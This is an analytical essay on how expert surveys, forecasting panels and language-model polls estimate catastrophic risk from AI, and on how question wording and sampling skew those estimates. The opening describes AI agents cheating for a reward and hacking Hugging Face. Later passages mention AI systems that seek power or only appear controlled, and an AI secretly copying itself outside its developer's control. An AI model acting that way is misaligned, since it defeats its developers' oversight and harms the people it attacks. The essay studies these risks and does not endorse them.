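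The attack on Hugging Face, eight months after the last Delphi round, would have been hard to assign to a single category. OpenAI's agents were cheating for a reward, which the definitions put under misalignment. They were also good at hacking (dangerous capabilities), hundreds of them worked together in a way nobody had planned (multi-agent risks), and they exploited flaws in OpenAI's own systems (AI security). The attack doesn't fit under "weapons and cyberattacks", despite the name, because that category is for people who deliberately use AI to attack.

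Competitive dynamics raises a different problem because it is a cause, while most of the other items on the list are outcomes. Two experts who expect the same future could therefore give different answers. If a company racing its rivals releases a misaligned system, one expert might count the resulting disaster under both competitive dynamics and misalignment, while another counts it only under misalignment.

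For these reasons, the 24 probabilities cannot be added together. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe, which depends heavily on how the risks are related. If the 18 risks with at least a 10% probability were independent, that chance would be at least 85% (1 − 0.9^18). If they all described the same few disasters, it could be little more than 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk. The 2020 survey avoided some of this double counting through exclusions in its definitions. Misuse, for example, left out any misuse that belonged to the war scenario.

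Experts also had trouble with the baseline for measuring harm. One panellist, commenting on AI that works worse for some groups than for others, asked whether "harm" meant all the harm done or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. The question applies to every category, since there would be expensive cyberattacks and unequal incomes even without AI. As companies put AI into more of their products, more ordinary disasters will involve it somehow, and a respondent who counts all of those will give much higher numbers than one who counts only the extra damage.

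### Rating everything or choosing three

Before the Delphi study, the largest source of expert opinion on the subject was the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, with replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey predates reasoning models and agents that work for hours on their own, so it is now mostly of historical interest, but it remains the clearest demonstration of how format affects answers.

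The survey's respondents rated how much concern each of eleven worrying scenarios deserved. For false information, such as deepfakes, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme". The share was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, 73% each for authoritarian control and for dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening inequality. For six of the eleven scenarios, more than half of respondents chose one of these top two ratings. Respondents rated each scenario separately, so they could give one a high rating without lowering their ratings of the others.

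Each expert on the Delphi panel also saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). The experts did not agree on a top concern. Even the most common choice got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have got if everyone had picked three at random.

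The risks also rank differently in the two formats. Overreliance on AI was eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity. People may worry about overreliance for reasons that a scale of deaths and dollars leaves out. Specialists, who rated severity only in subjects they knew, may also have seen it as less serious than the wider panel did.

Small changes in wording affected the answers in 2023. The general question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. A different group was asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the narrower question should have had the lower answer. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome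 easier to picture and therefore seem more likely, as details do in a story.

Opinion shifted less than the doubling suggests. People asked for small probabilities tend to say 5% or 10% and rarely anything in between, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%.

Answers about dates were even more sensitive to wording. Respondents forecast an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave 2116 for every *occupation*. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the second date should not be later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. Many respondents evidently pictured something different when they read the second question, perhaps a surgeon or a plumber instead of a list of separate skills.

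### Who gets asked

In February 2026, the organisers of a private summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related fields. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

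That is five times the median on the general question in 2023, but the summit's question did not mention AI, and at least one respondent was thinking partly of nuclear war. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One who put extinction below 10% saw a significant chance of disempowerment and thought it might not be so bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind were around.

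Respondents most strongly favoured more work on human takeovers that use AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, with 43 of the 59 wanting more or much more effort on these. On average, respondents leaned very slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. This was mainly the view of those who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more effort. The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

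The organisers asked how the field should change its current allocation of effort, most of which had long gone into misaligned AI, so the answers don't show that respondents thought human takeovers likelier than AI takeovers. A respondent could consider misalignment by far the greater danger and still think that the next researcher should work on coups. Respondents also seem to have read the question in two ways. Some wrote that everything on the list deserved more, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another.

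One critic objected that the organisers invited people partly because they shared a particular cluster of views, then circulated memos by prominent members of that cluster arguing for more work on human takeover. The critic said the organisers then polled these guests and presented the result as what leaders in the field believe, and guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another commenter said a fair sample would need groups such as MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers.

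The organisers replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos became prominent, and that many people probably answered before they had read any. This answers part of the complaint about the memos but not the one about the invitations, and the organisers accepted that an event on existential risk attracts people who already take it seriously. The 25% is best read as the view of people who have chosen this work as a career, and is close to useless as a measure of what AI experts in general believe.

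The Delphi study has a milder form of the same problem. Its team could trace 826 invitations, which produced 163 participants. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. About 79% of the panel came from North America or Europe, and only nine people worked at leading AI companies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, especially about their own subject.

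That last tendency affects the ranking as well as the overall level. Each risk was rated by people who know about it, 120 for dangerous capabilities, 66 for inequality and 34 for environmental harm, which stayed at 12% with mitigations. If specialists in one subject happen to be gloomier, their risk will rank higher even though nobody judged it to be worse than the others.

Even these specialists disagreed, most sharply about the catastrophic end of the scale, and misalignment was among the risks that divided them most. Some panellists expected that by 2030 AI could do a week or two of engineering work unaided and use such skills to attack infrastructure. Others thought that AI had no goals of its own and that this category of risk was implausible. They still disagreed after two rounds of reading one another's reasons. The average of 17% therefore reflects neither group's view, just as the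 2020 medians reflected the views of very few respondents.

### Asking the language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word, on 6 November. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of human answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70%.

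| Respondents | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, caused by inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| Language models, November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 10.0% | 10.2% |

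Developers train the models on much of the same text, including the 2023 survey, news stories about it and many arguments over the right number, so the models' close agreement is not equivalent to agreement among 241 independent experts. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answer plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by the training that teaches models how to present themselves. A model that has learned to sound moderate may favor 10% because it is high enough to convey serious concern but low enough not to alarm anyone. Averaging the five runs for each model also removed some of the variation, whereas each human answered once.

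Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones but did not give higher estimates. Estimates did rise with price, from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Price is a rough guide to capability, so more capable models may give higher estimates, perhaps because their answers reflect some information about their own abilities. But they may equally have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk, or been trained differently. Kauk suggests testing this by removing published estimates from a model's training data and checking whether its answer changes.

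The models also had to choose the most likely cause from the four sources of risk that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. They chose rogue AI in 88% of answers, the AI race in 10%, organisational failures in 1% and malicious use in almost none. This looks like a much stronger verdict than researchers gave in 2020, when the median respondent attributed half of the risk to misaligned AI.

The format could account for most of the difference. The models had to choose one cause, so a model that rated rogue AI only slightly more likely than the rest would have named it every time. Seventy-five researchers who each gave misaligned AI 50% and every other cause much less would have produced a figure of 100% under the same rule. The list also had no "other" option, which had the highest median of any single option in 2020.

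The descriptions of the pathways in Kauk's prompt also favoured rogue AI. The prompt defined rogue AI by "the inherent difficulty in controlling agents far more intelligent than humans" and mentioned systems that seek power or only appear to be under control, which closely matches the outcome in the question, permanent disempowerment. The description of malicious use listed bioterrorism, uncontrolled agents and propaganda, which sound less final. The prompt included the slow replacement of people in the economy only as an example of the AI race, in which companies automate labour until everyone depends on AI. A model that rated gradual disempowerment the most likely route would have had to call it a race, even if it predicted that ordinary cost-cutting would be enough.

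### Testing the questionnaire

The simplest way for survey designers to measure these effects is to split respondents at random and give each half a different list. One half might see "misaligned AI" as a single entry and misuse as three, while the other half sees the reverse. If the total for misaligned AI stayed near 50% in both groups, the figure would reflect what people believe. If it fell to 30% in the group that saw it as a single entry, much of the ranking would come from how the list was divided.

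A second test would separate causes from outcomes. Respondents would first divide 100 points among mutually exclusive outcomes, such as extinction, permanent rule by a few people and permanent rule by AI systems. They would then estimate how much less likely each outcome would be without a race between developers. An expert who thinks racing is an underlying cause of most disasters could record this without counting any disaster twice. This would lengthen the questionnaire, and Saeri and colleagues already doubted that their panel could handle more questions.

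Changes to the list of pathways could be tested first on language models. Kauk collected 3,220 valid answers from them in a day, and could repeat the exercise with an "other" option, with gradual disempowerment as a separate entry, or with malicious use described in terms as final as those for rogue AI. The results would be weak evidence about the real danger, but a change that shifts the models' answers might well shift people's answers too.

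## Forecasting panels and their record

Most survey answers about AI catastrophe can never be scored as right or wrong, because terms such as "disempowerment" are too open to interpretation. Forecasting panels ask narrower questions so that the answers can eventually be scored and used to measure the forecasters' accuracy. So far, most of the questions with known answers have been much less important than the ones people care about.

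### Turning a pathway into a question

A forecasting question needs a threshold, a date and a source before it can be resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) turns the fear that AI will help criminals into a question about the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI. (The institute studies forecasting methods, and its chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock.) Those losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts' median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Anyone will be able to look up the FBI's figure for 2031, but it will exclude unreported losses.

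A forecasting question's threshold can exclude the kind of event it was meant to capture. The same experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

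A forecasting question can also become unanswerable when the source meant to settle it disappears. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, but OpenAI then dropped persuasion from its list of risks.

No official statistic will record when AGI arrives, so question writers rely on people to judge whether it has. One question in a 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A newer panel predicts whether most of its own members will agree that AGI exists. Both methods guarantee an answer, but forecasters have to predict people's opinions as well as the technology.

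### The tournament of 2022

According to Hadshar and the institute, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters had unusually good records on questions that resolved within about two years. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general. Participants forecast alone, then in teams, and later debated with the other group.

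The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. They could not wait until 2100 to pay participants, so on the long-range questions they rewarded them for predicting one another's forecasts. This gives participants a reason to think carefully about what other careful people would conclude, but it could also reward conformity.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
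|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Humans go extinct, from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Humans go extinct because of AI | 3% | 0.38% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Some of the disagreement about AI was over whether very powerful AI would arrive at all. When superforecasters assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI, to about 1%. That is still a third of what the AI experts estimated without the assumption.

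Four months of discussion barely moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when the outcome will come too late to affect anyone's reputation. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

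Participants recalled that many of them were tired of the exercise by the time the two groups met, and that a reply to a written comment could take over a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

The difference between the experts and the superforecasters reflects who volunteered as well as what specialists know. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

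### The first results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
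| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Yet across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. This is partly because AI and climate experts both expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about green technology. For example, experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

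Individual forecasters from either group did worse than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favours such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-range risks, including extinction. The superforecasters' poor record on AI is a good reason to doubt their view that powerful AI was far off. But their estimate of the extinction risk if powerful AI did arrive was still only about 1%, so we cannot use their record to settle the rest of their disagreement with the experts.

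### A panel that keeps answering

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers a new set of questions roughly every month. It began with 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public and more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

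Following the same people matters because an average can change when different people answer. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters for the same reason. In the panel's first and eighth waves, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is "technology of the century", like electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. The participants and questions differ from those of 2022, but events seem to have brought the two groups closer together, which four months of argument in 2022 failed to do.

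The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, also covered AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065.

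"AGI by 2050" is therefore easy to misread, because the experts' figures imply a 40% chance by that year (half of 80%) and an even chance only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave the same 80% but a slightly earlier median date, 2047.

### Risk in a slow world and a rapid one

In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes more than a tenth of humanity to die within five years. They estimated it for a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and for a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical work.

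| AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median expert's figures. Forecasters on both sides agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would provoke protective measures before one killed so many people. Carlsmith's fifth premise, about whether power-seeking AI can still be contained after a trillion-dollar disaster, depends on much the same question.

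Experts attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Those who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. By that reasoning, a future pandemic or nuclear war might count as AI-related because AI was in use everywhere, so the 67% partly reflects how people classify disasters.

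Combining the columns into one estimate requires the probability of each future. The panel's first results seemed to put these at 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. If the risk under moderate progress lay between the risks in the other two futures, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be about 4% to 8%.

The 23% and 28% are predictions of the share of panellists who would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality, not probabilities of the scenarios. A forecaster might see a 60% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 56%, the most likely share is 90%, and the probability of rapid progress is 60%. Nobody can tell from a single answer which of these a panellist meant. After critics pointed this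 out in November 2025, the institute changed its wording from a 23% chance to a 23% share of panellists.

Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee. Respondents who expected less had no lower option. One of the researchers replied that panellists only had to choose the closest scenario, and that some thought the slow one had already arrived.

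### Three sizes of catastrophe

The panel's estimate of 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress, is far lower than that of the MIT Delphi study, in which experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by that date. Much of the difference comes from the thresholds. The Delphi study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, while the panel's threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues warn that their more lenient definition makes their results difficult to compare with tournament figures, which run from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

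The panel also considered a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters mostly expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. A high probability for this event therefore mostly reflects risks other than AI takeover.

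Assuming the event happens by 2050, experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 16%, which falls within the Delphi study's range.

| Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi: 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm from one type of risk | 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks, 21.5% for the highest |
| Panel: 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2031 | About 16% (implied) |
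| Panel: more than 10% of people die | 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |

Multiplying medians is only a rough check, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three forecasters give the event a 90%, 62% and 20% chance by 2050. If they put the chance of it coming by 2031, assuming it happens by 2050, at 50%, 10% and 25%, the medians are 62% and 25%, as in the panel. Their overall probabilities for 2031 are then 45%, 6% and 5%, with a median of 6%. If the same conditional chances are reordered as 25%, 50% and 10%, that median rises to about 23%. The product of the medians is exactly right if forecasters who think the event more likely also expect it sooner. That seems plausible, but the published medians are not enough to confirm it.

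The two studies also differ more than 16% and 21.5% suggest. The panel's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower, which should push its figure up. The Delphi study covered gradual and intangible harm, such as democratic collapse, as well as single events, and it reported averages, which a few very high answers can raise. Still, the figures are close enough to show that the panel is not especially relaxed about AI. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from questions about different disasters.

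The panel's two thresholds, like the Delphi scale, do not measure control. Deaths are much easier to measure than loss of control, which is probably why the 2022 tournament used extinction even though its name refers to existential risk.

### Economic growth under the same assumptions

Conditional questions can also separate two kinds of disagreement. If one economist predicts 2% growth and another 4%, they may disagree about AI progress or about the economy. Asking both to forecast growth under the same assumed AI progress shows which. A working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and several universities reports forecasts of AI's economic effects from 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

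The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports growth forecasts from the panel's tenth wave. The median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year recently. The median expert gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more.

That would be an extraordinary boom, but it is far below the 18% growth that Korinek and Suh's model reaches after full automation. The panellists had to assume AI that equals the best humans at mental and physical tasks, so they may expect something else to hold the economy back, such as regulation, slow adoption or scarce resources. Or they may not have fully imagined the scenario, as Yudkowsky suspects of people who multiply long chains of probabilities. The growth figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

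### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Another group expected rapid progress from the start. At the end of 2024, 421 people recruited largely through an AI newsletter and social media made predictions for 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI reviewed the accuracy of the group's predictions.

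| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
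| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were good at predicting benchmarks and worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so, as in the tournament, short-range accuracy did not show whose long-range view was right.

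The institute's experts have been slower to anticipate technical progress. In the fourth wave, in late 2025, they predicted AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems used as a sign of whether AI could help improve itself. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the test was crude. A reader pointed out that it had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and earlier models had together already solved three.

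Other forecasts fell behind events almost as quickly:

- In the eighth wave, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed.
- Experts expected eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028. If the horizon has since doubled every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November for 50% success, it passed eight hours around October 2026.
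- In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.
- In 2025, only 23% of experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on its hardest tier.

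One early success does not refute a 60% forecast, but all of these errors underestimated the speed of progress, so the panel's dates for AGI are probably too late as well. It is hard to judge by how much, because the panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, while progress has been unusually fast in mathematics and programming. The AI Futures Project's AI 2027, by contrast, predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred in 2025.

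### Wording and rare events

Estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on the format in which people give them. In a survey of the public connected with the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

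The examples may have mattered as much as the format, since a list of very rare events encourages low estimates. An employee of the institute, commenting on the tournament announcement, thought the effect was probably weaker for its participants because experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That is likely, but even a much weaker effect would be large. If the format changed experts' answers by only a factor of a hundred, their 3% chance of extinction from AI could have been 0.03%.

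Participants may also have been influenced by earlier estimates. The background material on AI risk listed seven, four of which were exactly 5%. Experts who saw them and answered 3% may not have been giving independent estimates.

Short summaries of forecasts can also mislead. Good Judgment, the company that runs the best-known group of superforecasters, objects to a post about the panel's fifth wave, which covered when AI will beat superforecasters at forecasting. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), it argues that "bullish" misdescribes their views and that the full report contained important qualifications. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the correction of the 23% figure shows that its general complaint has some basis.

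Forecasters of rare events get almost no feedback. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned before the tournament began that the usual tournament format suits this subject poorly, because accuracy feedback is slow and good short-range proxies are hard to find. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and someone who puts it at 0.38% both expect humanity to survive until 2030, so its survival will provide almost no evidence about which of them is right.

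One remedy is to look for earlier events that the two would disagree about. A Forecasting Research Institute project that began in 2022 searched for short-range questions whose answers would change estimates of long-range AI risk. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5% and sees a 20% chance that, by 2030, an AI system will secretly copy itself outside its developer's control. If that event would raise the estimate to 13%, its absence should lower the estimate to 3%, because the two results, weighted by their probabilities, must average 5%. On average, the answer would move the estimate by 3.2 points. A question about next year's chip sales might move it by a tenth of a point, even if people can predict the sales accurately.

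In a related study, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find questions whose answers could narrow their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Even a well-chosen question would not necessarily narrow the gap, since the two groups might disagree about what its answer means.

### Pathways without good questions

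Forecasters have much better questions for some pathways than for others.

| Pathway | A question with a usable source | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | How long a software task can AI complete with 80% success? | Research judgment, and whether progress keeps accelerating |
| Misaligned AI takes over | Will AI kill more than 10% of people within five years? | Takeovers that most people survive |
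| A few people seize power | How many of the ten largest economies will the Economist Intelligence Unit class as authoritarian? | Smaller countries, and control that stays hidden |
| AI displaces workers | What share of new hires at 15 large technology companies will have at most a year's experience? | Other industries, and causes other than AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | No close match | Nearly everything |

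The research question is the easiest to settle, but it measures capability rather than the feedback that would produce an intelligence explosion. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey meant to address this gap. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if certain hypothetical results occurred. Because the sample was small, the survey was more useful for finding disagreements than for producing reliable numbers.

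The question on authoritarian states works fairly well because an outside organisation publishes the ratings. China and Russia are now the only authoritarian states in the top ten. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight large democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The figure covers ordinary democratic decline as well as coups, so it is not an estimate of how often AI will help someone seize power.

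On displacement, the median expert expects the share of junior hires to stay near its present 7% until 2040, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Experts also expect leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee in 2030, up from $14.2 million. Value per employee better reflects workers' loss of leverage, because it falls if a company needs more people to create the same value, but it also moves with the stock market.

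The panel has forecast several quantities related to gradual disempowerment. The median expert expects generative AI to assist 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and 15% of adults to use AI for companionship every day. If AI progresses rapidly, the average user would want $1,500 to give up chatbots for a month in 2030. These figures measure use and dependence, but people can depend on a technology, as they do on electricity, without losing control to it. Life satisfaction would be no better as a warning sign, because forecasters expect it to remain almost flat whether AI progresses slowly or rapidly.

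A better indicator would show whether people can still overrule an AI system and manage without it. Official statistics already include labour's share of national income, which measures part of people's economic leverage. Governments could also publish how often officials reject an AI recommendation and whether the rejection stands. A very low rejection rate could mean that the advice is excellent or that nobody is checking it, so auditors would need to plant errors and count how many officials catch.

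The hypothetical lender that could no longer assess a loan without its agents suggests a more direct test. A banking regulator could require every lender to switch off its AI for one week a year and still process 80% of its normal applications. Forecasters could then predict what share of lenders will pass in 2035, according to the regulator's annual report. This question has a threshold, a date and a source, although the regulator would have to create the last of these. The test would detect lost skills even while profits were rising, but not whether AI had changed what the managers wanted.
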